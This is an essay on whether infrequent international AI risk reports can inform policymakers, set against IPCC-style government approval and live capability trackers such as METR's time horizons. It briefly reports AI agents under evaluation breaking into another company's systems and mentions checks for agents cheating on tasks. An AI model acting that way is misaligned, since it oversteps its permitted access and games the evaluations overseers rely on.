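# Can infrequent international reports on AI risk inform policymakers?

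## What the international reports are and how they are made

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI), buy it or protect people from its misuse need to know what it can do and what harm it can cause. Two international groups of experts now publish periodic assessments of these questions, which means they review the scientific evidence and issue their findings in dated editions at fixed intervals, about once a year. The International AI Safety Report, a series chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) consists of 40 experts whom the United Nations General Assembly appointed in February 2026.

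Ministers' decisions don't follow the reports' publication schedule. Suppose a minister has to decide in December 2026 whether a company may offer a powerful new AI model to the public. The latest full International AI Safety Report would be ten months old, with evidence only up to the end of November 2025, and the UN Panel's only general report would be five months old. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a similar case. Before OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched its model GPT-5.6 for the public on 9 July 2026, the US government asked it to limit access to "trusted partners" so that there was time to assess the model's capabilities. A report from February could give officials background for that request, but not test results for GPT-5.6.

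Whether reports this infrequent can inform such a minister depends partly on who writes them, what rules the writers follow, and how much time passes between the last piece of evidence and publication.

### From Bletchley Park to the 2026 edition

The leaders who met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 wanted a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI (models and systems that can perform many kinds of tasks). The UK Government commissioned the work. According to the International AI Safety Report's press release, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced models, still houses the secretariat. A second team is based at Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio belongs to.

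An interim report came out in May 2024, the month of the follow-up summit in Seoul. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and the second on 3 February 2026, in time for the summit India hosted later that month. The schedule follows the summits, and nobody seems to have based the yearly interval on how fast the evidence changes. Between full editions, the team issues Key Updates, which are short reports on one theme. The International AI Safety Report's first Key Update (2025), published in October, acknowledges that AI moves "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Second key update* (2025), dates the second to 25 November 2025, ten weeks before the next full edition.

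### How the Safety Report's writers produce an edition

Work on the 2026 edition began almost as soon as the previous one was published. The 2026 edition lists two advisers to the chair for a planning phase that ran from February to July 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). That left about five months for most of the drafting before the evidence cut-off, after which the writers add no new evidence.

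More than 30 people write the text. The two lead writers for 2026 were Stephen Clare, who is independent, and Carina Prunkl of Inria, the French national institute for computer science. They worked with three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. The writers come from universities, think tanks and research organisations, and none lists an AI developer as an employer. Their views differ widely. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton has argued that AI will change society slowly, as earlier technologies did, while Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought studies whether AI could set off a runaway acceleration of AI research. The report carries a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, including Bengio.

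Outside specialists comment on the early drafts. The writers then put together a consolidated draft, which goes to an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by 29 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The countries include China, India, Saudi Arabia and Rwanda but not the United States, which is a sizeable gap because American companies build most of the leading models. Nominees need not be diplomats. The Australian department names Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, CSIRO, as its representative. Panel members give only technical feedback and do not endorse any policy by taking part.

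The same draft goes to 24 senior advisers. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists to warn that humans could lose control of AI, as well as the economist Daron Acemoglu and Arvind Narayanan, who, with Kapoor, made the case for slow change. Civil society groups and 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, also read it. Developers can therefore dispute claims about their own products before the public sees them. This helps catch errors, because developers know things about their models that outsiders don't, but it also gives them a chance to soften unwelcome findings. To guard against this, no reviewer has a veto. Bengio and colleagues say the writers consider the comments and incorporate them "where appropriate".

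The chair is ultimately responsible for the Safety Report. Governments approve the UN climate panel's summaries line by line, but the Safety Report has no equivalent step. A government that dislikes a finding can have its nominee object, but the writers can overrule the nominee.

The 2026 edition uses evidence "published before December 2025". It was published on 3 February 2026, when its newest evidence was about two months old. If the next edition comes out a year later, that evidence will be about fourteen months old by then. How outdated a finding becomes in that time varies a lot by subject.

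### What the 2026 edition covers

Bengio and colleagues narrowed the second edition to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The new edition drops bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered. Their stated reasons are that careful analysis is most valuable where scientific understanding is weakest, and that the UN Panel and others can address the broader social effects.

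The report still covers a wide range of risks. Malicious use includes scams and other criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Systemic risks include effects on the labour market and on people's ability to make their own informed choices. The last chapter covers how developers and governments manage these risks, from tests before release to the particular difficulty of open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can't be recalled once released.

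Each section also covers what has changed since the last edition, what makes the subject hard for policymakers, and which evidence is missing. The list of missing evidence may stay current the longest. New capabilities can make a test score out of date within months, but gaps in data, such as how common AI-assisted fraud is, tend to last longer. The second edition also contains forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for 2030, which range from stagnation to faster progress than today's. These are meant to remain useful after the report's cut-off date, because a minister can plan for a range of futures even when the description of current systems is out of date.

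### The UN Panel

The United Nations started later. According to Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington, a High-Level Advisory Body to the Secretary-General spent nearly a year mapping the gaps in international discussions of AI and concluded that these discussions needed a factual basis in science. Member states promised a scientific panel in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The General Assembly created it without a vote on 26 August 2025, through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). In February 2026 the Assembly voted to appoint the panel's members, with the United States voting against.

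Those members serve three-year terms that end on 11 February 2029. They come from all five of the UN's regional groups and from fields ranging from core technical AI to ethics and policy. Two are from the United States and two are from China. Bengio co-chairs the Panel with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. Members serve in a personal capacity, and as UN "experts on mission" each has promised not to accept instructions from any government. The UN does not review or approve their findings, but it provides the secretariat, with support from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation.

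The Assembly confined the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to non-military AI. In its *Preliminary Report* (2026), the Panel interprets this as excluding military applications, autonomous weapons, and the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where it concerns the military domain.

The Panel wrote that first report very quickly. Its members first met in March 2026 and held one three-day plenary in person and more than 60 meetings online. They published the report on 1 July, before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN conference in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Three editors from the United Nations University helped with the drafting and answered to the Panel on matters of substance. The members agreed on the text by "broad consensus", and they did not each have to endorse every point.

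The report has no stated evidence cut-off. Its sources run to at least 1 June 2026, so the newest evidence was about a month old at publication, half the lag of the Safety Report. The Panel published this quickly by doing less review beforehand. The preliminary report describes itself as a foundation for wider consultation with external experts, so that consultation comes after publication. It also contains small errors, such as listing the same *Science* article on flattering chatbots twice in a row in the references. These problems don't discredit the findings, many of which rest on older, well-tested work, but the findings are still preliminary. The Panel plans its next annual report for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the UN Panel's *Preliminary Report* page. The UN Panel's press release (2026) of 1 July describes the 2027 report as its first comprehensive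 one.

The Panel covers topics that the Safety Report deliberately leaves out. Its mandate is to assess opportunities as well as risks, and its seven domains include agriculture, human rights, culture and child safety. Some of its most practical material is about places far from any AI laboratory. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. A health minister in Addis Ababa can act on that this year or next, and will find nothing so specific in a report on frontier AI.

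The two bodies overlap. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other. Two other members of the UN Panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the Safety Report, and the Panel cites the Safety Report repeatedly. Readers should therefore not count agreement between the two as two independent confirmations.

Since July the UN Panel has also issued two thematic briefs, which are short papers on a single subject. The first covers a summer incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The Panel released it on 21 September with the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The second covers how countries can build AI capacity. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) gives its release date as 22 November, while the UN Innovation Network's library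 entry, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, has the date 20 November. The Safety Report's team appears to have published nothing since its February edition.

| Date | Body | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | International AI Safety Report | Interim report |
| January 2025 | International AI Safety Report | First edition |
| October 2025 | International AI Safety Report | First Key Update |
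| 25 November 2025 | International AI Safety Report | Second Key Update |
| 3 February 2026 | International AI Safety Report | Second edition (evidence from before December 2025) |
| 1 July 2026 | UN Panel | Preliminary report (no stated cut-off; sources to at least 1 June 2026) |
| 21 September 2026 | UN Panel | Thematic brief on loss of control |
| 20 or 22 November 2026 | UN Panel | Thematic brief on AI capacity |
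| May 2027 (planned) | UN Panel | Annual report |

### Why neither body recommends policy

Neither report tells policymakers what to do. Bengio and colleagues state that they make no specific policy recommendations, and the UN Panel's mandate calls for work that is "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The writers can report, for example, that 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models in 2025, and that most such measures remain voluntary, but they leave policymakers to decide whether to make the measures compulsory.

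The UN Panel explains this restraint by saying that a purely scientific character should make its findings comparable across regions and resilient to political cycles. Members can also agree more easily when they make no recommendations. A Chinese and a French nominee can both accept a finding about how well AI systems discover software flaws, because the finding commits neither government to anything. A recommendation to license such systems would require years of negotiation between diplomats. Evidence alone also couldn't settle whether to license them, because how much risk a country should accept in return for the benefits is a political judgement.

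In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke writes that governments want assessments attuned to political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, calls the balance between the two a "fragile equilibrium" and warns that institutions that lose it also lose their authority. The rule against recommendations is one way to keep that balance.

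The reports sometimes stray slightly from the rule against giving advice. The UN Panel calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for a continuing dialogue between developers, governments and scientists, and adds that "more sustained processes are needed". A government hostile to a UN role in AI would read that as advice. Bengio and colleagues also come close to giving advice when they write that layering several safeguards makes risk management more robust, although this is a technical claim that other researchers can test. Useful writing about risk management probably can't avoid some advice of this kind.

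### The evidence dilemma

Both groups say their work matters because of the same problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. AI systems gain capabilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. For policymakers, "acting too early can lead to entrenching ineffective interventions", but waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed.

The UN Panel adopted the term and cites the Safety Report for it. The Panel argues that policymakers need evidence before they make important decisions, but research lags behind the technology, so "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late" to make them. A later chapter of its report describes a choice between deciding now with insufficient scientific grounding and waiting until intervention may no longer work.

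The two versions differ slightly. The Safety Report treats both acting too early and acting too late as harmful, and counts an entrenched bad rule as a harm in its own right. The UN Panel spells out the harms of delay but says little about those of haste, so its wording slightly favours early action. A minister who reads only one of the two should be aware of this difference.

The dilemma is sharper for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence robust for harms from AI-generated media and for weaknesses in cybersecurity. For risks that future capabilities may bring, they have to rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. A yearly review can help policymakers a lot with the first kind of risk by collecting and checking scattered findings. For the second kind, there may be little to collect yet, and the next important result may appear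 soon after the report's cut-off date.

The UN Panel judges the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and one remedy it lists is to keep measuring AI systems after their release. In this report, live monitoring means public tracking of AI capabilities, incidents or behaviour that its operators update as data arrive. For example, the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain databases of AI incidents.

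A government can also make or commission its own evaluation of AI risk, called a national assessment, to inform its decisions. One such assessment, for which the US government had OpenAI hold back GPT-5.6, dealt with that one model in the weeks before its public launch.

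## The case for slow, broad and authoritative reports

Officials in other countries had little reason to rely on the US government's assessment of GPT-5.6. Chinese officials, for instance, could suspect the US of protecting an American company, and US officials would be just as suspicious of a Chinese assessment of a Chinese model. Supporters of international reports argue that governments that want to agree on limits for AI need one account of what it does, and that rivals won't accept that account from each other. They believe only a broad group of scientists working through several rounds of review can write one that all sides will use.

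Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) make this case in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, written after a July 2024 workshop held by the Oxford Martin School and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation risks depended on a shared scientific understanding, though such an understanding doesn't guarantee cooperation. The historical claim is plausible but hard to test, since nobody can observe how climate diplomacy would have gone without a scientific panel.

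International reports also serve governments that can't test AI systems themselves. Without such reports, a small country with no testers of its own often has to rely on what developers say about their products. Pouget and colleagues expected most countries to have no AI safety institute for the foreseeable future. When the General Assembly appointed the UN Panel, UN Secretary-General António Guterres similarly said the Panel would let all member states engage "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

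### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Research on environmental policy offers a way to judge whether such a report will be of use. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, compared cases in which scientists tried to inform decisions about water in the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasts, farming research and North Atlantic fisheries. They found that information needs three properties to influence a decision:

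- **Salience** is the relevance of the information to a choice someone actually faces. Farmers need to know when the rain will come as well as how much will fall. Information that arrives too early or too late lacks salience, however good it is.
- **Credibility** is whether the user believes the information meets scientific standards. Most ministers can't check this themselves, so they go by who took part, how the work was done and whether the organisation has been right before.
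- **Legitimacy** is whether the user sees the process as unbiased and fair, which includes whether it took their own concerns into account.

Credibility, salience and legitimacy all depend on who is judging. Policymakers in Paris may find a report credible while those in Washington consider it illegitimate. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) concludes that efforts to link science to action are more likely to work when they increase all three at once.

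Cash and colleagues also argue that each property has a threshold, so a report that falls short on one can fail even if it does well on the other two. Some of the world's best-known biodiversity scientists wrote the Global Biodiversity Assessment in the 1990s, but the governments it was meant for had little interest in the questions it addressed and largely ignored it. In its early years, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, put most of its effort into credibility, and participants from developing countries began to ask why so few of their scientists were involved.

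A report's relevance, credibility and fairness can conflict. If ministers help to choose the questions, the answers become more relevant to them, but outsiders may suspect that politics shaped the science. Isolating the scientists protects their credibility but makes them more likely to answer questions no minister has asked. Inviting more countries makes the process fairer but can shift the subject until the report no longer suits any particular reader.

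The properties can also support each other. In southwest Nebraska, farmers and water managers told scientists which rules they wanted to test on a computer model of the local aquifer, such as a cap on pumping. Federal scientists supplied the modelling and peer review, and technicians from the local water district supplied measurements from wells. The farmers got answers to their own questions from a model that used local data. But this arrangement developed over decades, starting in the 1970s, and AI policymakers don't have that long.

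The main weakness of a slow report is that it can arrive too late. *Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy* (Sarkki, Niemelä and colleagues, 2013) draws on two workshops and eight interviews with scientists and policymakers who had worked on biodiversity assessments. Participants described a trade-off in which peer review and wide consultation make advice more credible and legitimate but can delay it until it no longer matters. One policymaker complained that "we cannot wait for three years" for a peer-reviewed study, while others warned that publishing too early can destroy trust. Slow review doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The IPCC's 2007 report included an unjustified projection that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and the IPCC's opponents used it to attack the whole review process.

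Policymakers may rank these properties differently from scientists. *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)* draws on more than seventy interviews with policymakers in urban water management. It argues that the three properties mostly reflect how scientists see the problem, and that applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility better describe what policymakers need. The need for comprehensiveness favours a broad report, but the need for good timing counts against a slow one. The list also omits legitimacy, though legitimacy probably matters more in international AI policy because city water managers rarely have to negotiate with rival states.

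### How the IPCC gets governments to approve a text

Supporters of slow reports usually point to the IPCC as a model. Its 195 member governments decide whether to produce a report, set its timetable and approve its outline, and scientists then write the chapters. Three working groups cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change and ways to limit it. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023), each group's report goes through three reviews: one by experts, one by experts and governments, and one by governments alone. A synthesis report then combines the results. Pouget and colleagues put the whole process at five to seven years.

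The best-known step comes near the end, when governments approve each Summary for Policymakers line by line. De Pryck describes the process in *Governmental Approval*, drawing partly on her observation of IPCC plenary sessions between 2014 and 2022. A sentence appears on the screen and delegates ask for changes. The report's authors say whether their full report supports each change and suggest other wording. If only a few delegations still object, they meet the authors informally. For larger disputes, the chair sets up a separate meeting led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. The text passes once nobody asks to speak.

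If delegates and authors can't agree, the IPCC can record the disagreement in a footnote or the minutes, or the governments can agree to delete the passage. The authors also have some power. When governments came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice from the 2014 synthesis report, the authors threatened to resign, and the two sides compromised the next day.

Governments approve only the summaries line by line. According to an IPCC factsheet (2024), they "accept" the long underlying reports as comprehensive, objective and balanced without debating each line.

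The approval session usually lasts a week, or two when delegates meet online, so it takes up very little of the IPCC's five-to-seven-year cycle. Most of the time goes on planning, writing and reviewing the reports, and governments can delay those stages too. In *Delays and Disagreements* (Merner, 2025), a climate scientist who attended the IPCC's meeting in Hangzhou describes delegates from nearly 190 nations struggling to agree on the next steps of the current cycle. An AI body could therefore add an approval session without taking on the IPCC's whole timetable, provided governments didn't also negotiate the outline and the schedule.

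Governments that take part can make sure the report covers questions they care about, and their comments often make abstract sentences clearer. Above all, they gain a text that other governments can't easily disown. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that because all governments had approved the latest report, they had "full ownership of its contents". De Pryck notes that participants generally expect that nobody will question an approved summary later in the UN climate negotiations.

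### Does approval weaken the findings?

Some IPCC authors think governments change its reports for political reasons. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead a chapter of the 2014 report on limiting climate change, was surprised by how freely governments demanded changes "on purely political, as opposed to scientific bases", as Carbon Brief reported. Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* covers similar complaints about the 2023 synthesis report. It cites news reports that delegates from countries producing fossil fuels and meat secured changes that contradicted the scientific evidence.

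These accounts come from people who lost arguments or from journalists who spoke to them. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) is more systematic. It compares the final versions of eight IPCC summaries with the drafts sent to governments. Every summary grew, by 17% to 53%. The summary studied most closely, on the impacts of climate change, had 886 revisions. Its authors made 598 of these before the approval session began, mostly to improve clarity, scientific rigour and explanation. The other 288 were made during the session and more often addressed policy relevance or added examples.

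The cuts fell on a few sensitive subjects. The 2014 summary on limiting climate change lost three figures and ten panels of figures that showed emissions by region or by countries' income. Its section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. Governments were then preparing to negotiate the Paris Agreement, and this material was relevant to who should cut emissions and whether earlier treaties had worked. The study takes a fairly positive view of the process, but one of its four authors, Christopher Field, had helped to lead the IPCC, and the team sorted the revisions by purpose themselves. The word counts and the list of missing figures don't depend on the team's views.

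In *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026) used language models to score about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from all six IPCC assessments and ten major US and UK news outlets. They found that claims moved towards the severe end of the evidence between the technical reports and the summaries, and again between the summaries and the press. The claims stayed within the ranges that the IPCC accepts, and most of the shift came from emphasising the larger effects within those ranges. This is evidence against a general softening, and it weakens the accusation, which Pouget and colleagues mention, that political compromise has made IPCC predictions too optimistic.

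The two sets of findings are compatible, because a comparison of matching claims can't detect a figure that governments removed from the summary. Together, the studies suggest that government approval does little to weaken findings about nature but removes some findings about responsibility and about which policies work. Losing findings of that kind would be a serious loss for a report on AI. Governments might well approve a sentence saying that AI agents can find flaws in software, but they'd be much less likely to approve a chart comparing the safeguards on American and Chinese models. A minister deciding which models to allow into a hospital or a power company would find the chart more useful.

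### The proposal for two reports

Pouget and colleagues concluded that no single report on AI could meet every need. Including more countries slows the work and gives them more to disagree about. Broad coverage has the same effect, but a narrow report on the risks of advanced AI would frustrate the many governments that worry more about missing the benefits. Relying on peer-reviewed research keeps standards high but excludes much of the newest evidence, because AI researchers often publish important work without waiting for peer review. Companies also withhold much of the best data on AI capabilities and use.

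They therefore proposed two reports. Every few years, the UN would produce a broad report on benefits as well as risks, which governments would help shape much as they do at the IPCC. An international group of independent scientists would write a narrower report on advanced AI at least once a year. Governments might approve the questions for this report but would not control the answers. Its writers could then use evidence from companies after checking it, and could include forecasts, which governments would be tempted to dispute.

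Pouget and colleagues suggested that trusted intermediaries collect results from developers and remove sensitive details before sharing them. National AI safety institutes could do this. They could also jointly host the independent report, but in 2024 they represented only a few friendly, mostly wealthy governments, and China wasn't among them. The OECD had more experience producing yearly technical reports, though many countries see it as a club of rich nations. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific organisations from around the world, was less politically contentious but had less secure funding.

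Under the plan, legitimacy comes mainly from the slow UN report, while the independent report provides speed and technical depth. The plan's weak point is the link between the two. Countries that had no part in the independent report might reject both if the UN report relied on it too heavily, but without it, the UN's account of advanced AI could be years out of date. Pouget and colleagues recommended shared advisers and formal agreements between the two bodies, and warned against letting the UN's timetable delay the independent report.

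### What the UN adopted instead

In March 2025 a draft UN resolution proposed a committee of 20 experts and a separate 40-person advisory committee. The following month, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested giving the 40 advisory seats to member states. Trager had also co-written the two-report proposal, but the AIGI proposal is meant to achieve both speed and government approval through a single body.

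Under the plan, 15 to 20 experts without current ties to industry or government would write an annual report. Four working groups would write reports every six months to inform it, and could publish extra papers on urgent subjects. Industry and civil society would each have an advisory council. The 40 states would then vote on the annual report. Any state could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes.

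The states would need a two-thirds majority to approve the final text, so any 14 of them could block the report, whereas a single hostile government could do so under the IPCC's consensus rule. Morse and colleagues accept some political interference so that governments will publicise and use the findings.

The General Assembly chose neither plan. The UN Panel has no council of states, and governments don't vote on what it writes. The Panel's thematic briefs, however, resemble the extra papers that Morse and colleagues wanted.

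| Design | Who settles the text | Governments' part | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Authors and governments, by consensus | Approve the outline and each line of the summary | Five to seven years |
| Pouget and colleagues: UN report | Scientists and governments together | Similar to the IPCC | Several years |
| Pouget and colleagues: independent report | Scientists | May endorse the questions | At least yearly |
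| Morse and colleagues | Experts, subject to a vote of 40 states | Two-thirds majority to amend or approve | Yearly, with six-monthly group reports |
| UN Panel | 40 experts, by broad consensus | Appoint the members | Yearly, with thematic briefs |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair and writers | Nominate reviewers | About yearly, with Key Updates |

The closest precedent for the UN Panel is the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation. Governments can comment on its reports but don't approve them. Pouget and colleagues doubted that this model would suit AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions. They warned that a purely scientific process at the UN could dilute the content on AI risks and also lose the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

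The first half of that warning looks too pessimistic so far, since the Panel devoted its first thematic brief to loss of control. The second half has held up better, since there are now two roughly annual reports led by independent scientists but no AI report whose findings governments have approved. Governments wait up to a year for each edition without getting the shared ownership that makes the IPCC's slower process worthwhile.

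### Objections from Ireland and the United States

Governments can object to a report they didn't control, as Ireland did in 2024. Its representative on the expert panel for the interim International AI Safety Report published a short dissent, quoted by Pouget and colleagues, calling the report's general tone "excessively negative". Ireland couldn't insist on changes because the chair had full editorial control. At an IPCC session, the same complaint might have held up the text for hours.

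The dissent was mainly about the report's gloomy tone, and any report that covers only risks will be open to that complaint. The UN Panel partly addresses this complaint by assessing opportunities as well. Printing the dissent did the report little harm, because readers could see that a friendly government had read the text closely and objected mainly to its tone.

The United States raised a more basic objection in February 2026, when it asked for a recorded vote on the UN Panel's members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states recorded no vote. The US representative called the Panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and ..." and told the UN not to try to regulate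 or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The Panel had not published anything yet, so the objection was to the UN's right to do the work at all. The United States also had no nominee on the panel that reviewed the 2026 Safety Report.

This is a serious failure by the standards of the people who designed such reports. Pouget and colleagues wanted the host of the independent report to bring in, at the very least, the countries most involved in developing and deploying advanced AI. Morse and colleagues wrote that excluding leading AI countries from their proposed council would significantly undermine the Panel's credibility and legitimacy.

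Credibility has probably suffered less than feared. Two Americans sit on the UN Panel, and American companies commented on the draft of the Safety Report, so the writers still have access to much of the relevant expertise. Legitimacy has suffered more, mainly in Washington. The Panel has wide support elsewhere. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for it, as did Russia and China.

That support came with conditions. Britain's representative asked the members to agree on and publish rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. China wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained over Russia's nominee, citing reports that the expert had links to a state-owned bank. Each government judged fairness by its own test, as Cash and colleagues would predict.

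Defenders of the reports reasonably answer the American absence by pointing out that most of the governments that need this advice don't build frontier models. These governments have to decide whether their schools, banks and ministries should use models built elsewhere, and they can use a report even if the United States rejects it. The UN Panel's independence also protects it, because it needed no government's permission to publish. Under IPCC rules, an American delegation could have disputed every line of the summary.

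American participation wouldn't have ensured American acceptance, either. In 2018 the United States joined in approving the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of global warming, but stated in the minutes that its approval didn't mean it endorsed all of the findings. Later that year it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a move to "welcome" the report at the UN climate talks.

The reply works for a health ministry choosing software, but much less well for an agreement between the United States and China on how to test or limit frontier models. Both governments would have to accept the same facts, and the United States has rejected the UN's authority to establish them. American negotiators can still choose to use the Panel's evidence, but the Panel can't hold them to a text they never approved.

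## The case for live monitoring

Even negotiators who trusted the UN Panel completely couldn't use its July report to judge a model released in November. Supporters of live monitoring argue that decisions about today's models require current data on them. Public trackers can supply that data within days or weeks.

Events in early 2026 support this argument. METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, runs a public tracker of their time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task an AI system can complete with a stated reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In January, the best model on the tracker, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a person five hours. On 20 February, 17 days after the 2026 Safety Report came out, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours.

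In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes how this result changed her forecast. On 14 January she had guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By 5 March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

The leaders of the Safety Report accept much of this argument. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, a Transformer article about their first Key Update, Bengio and Prunkl describe how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released new models with extra safeguards in 2025. OpenAI, for instance, added safeguards because it couldn't rule out that its models would help someone create a biological weapon. All of these releases came between the first and second editions of the annual report.

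Outsiders can also check a good tracker. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, and others have used them to redo its calculations. METR found a modelling mistake and corrected the page in March 2026, which lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

### Measuring what models can do

Epoch AI, a research organisation, collects results from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for AI models. It runs some of these tests itself, with consistent settings for every model, and takes other results from official leaderboards and original publications.

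A single benchmark is useful only for a short time. Epoch AI explains that a good model and a much better one can both score 100%, so their scores don't show which is better. It therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A statistical model gives each AI model a capability score and each benchmark a curve that links capability to the expected result. Because the benchmarks overlap, the index can compare an old model with a new one even if they never took the same test.

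The index covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are useful only for comparing models, and the ranking depends on the subject. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. A minister worried about cyberattacks would probably learn more from the software engineering score than from the overall one.

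Small leads may also be noise. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a new method for estimating the index's uncertainty and comparing two models directly. Epoch can score a new model once enough results exist, but many of those results come from other organisations, which test models on their own schedules.

METR's tracker uses human working time, a unit that is easier to picture. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Most of METR's tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the steps. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. An AI agent then attempts each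 task six times, and reviewers check whether it cheated in any run.

METR next fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the agent's successes and failures. The curve predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also explains. One way to write it is:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. METR's 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches 80%.

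tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes. Those two figures determine the whole curve. They imply a *b* of about 0.8, and a chance of about 26% that GPT-5 would complete a task that takes a person eight hours.

GPT-5's 50% horizon of about two hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long GPT-5 worked alone. AI agents usually finish much faster than people do. The 50% is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

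The right horizon for a minister to use depends on the decision. A criminal who can keep trying may be satisfied with a tool that works half the time, but a hospital would need one that works far more than 80% of the time. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

### The latest time horizons

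METR released its newest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which uses a set of tasks that includes much longer ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

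| Model | METR's figure from | 50% horizon | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 95% interval: 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | About 12 hours | 95% interval: 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week | Human times are mostly estimates |

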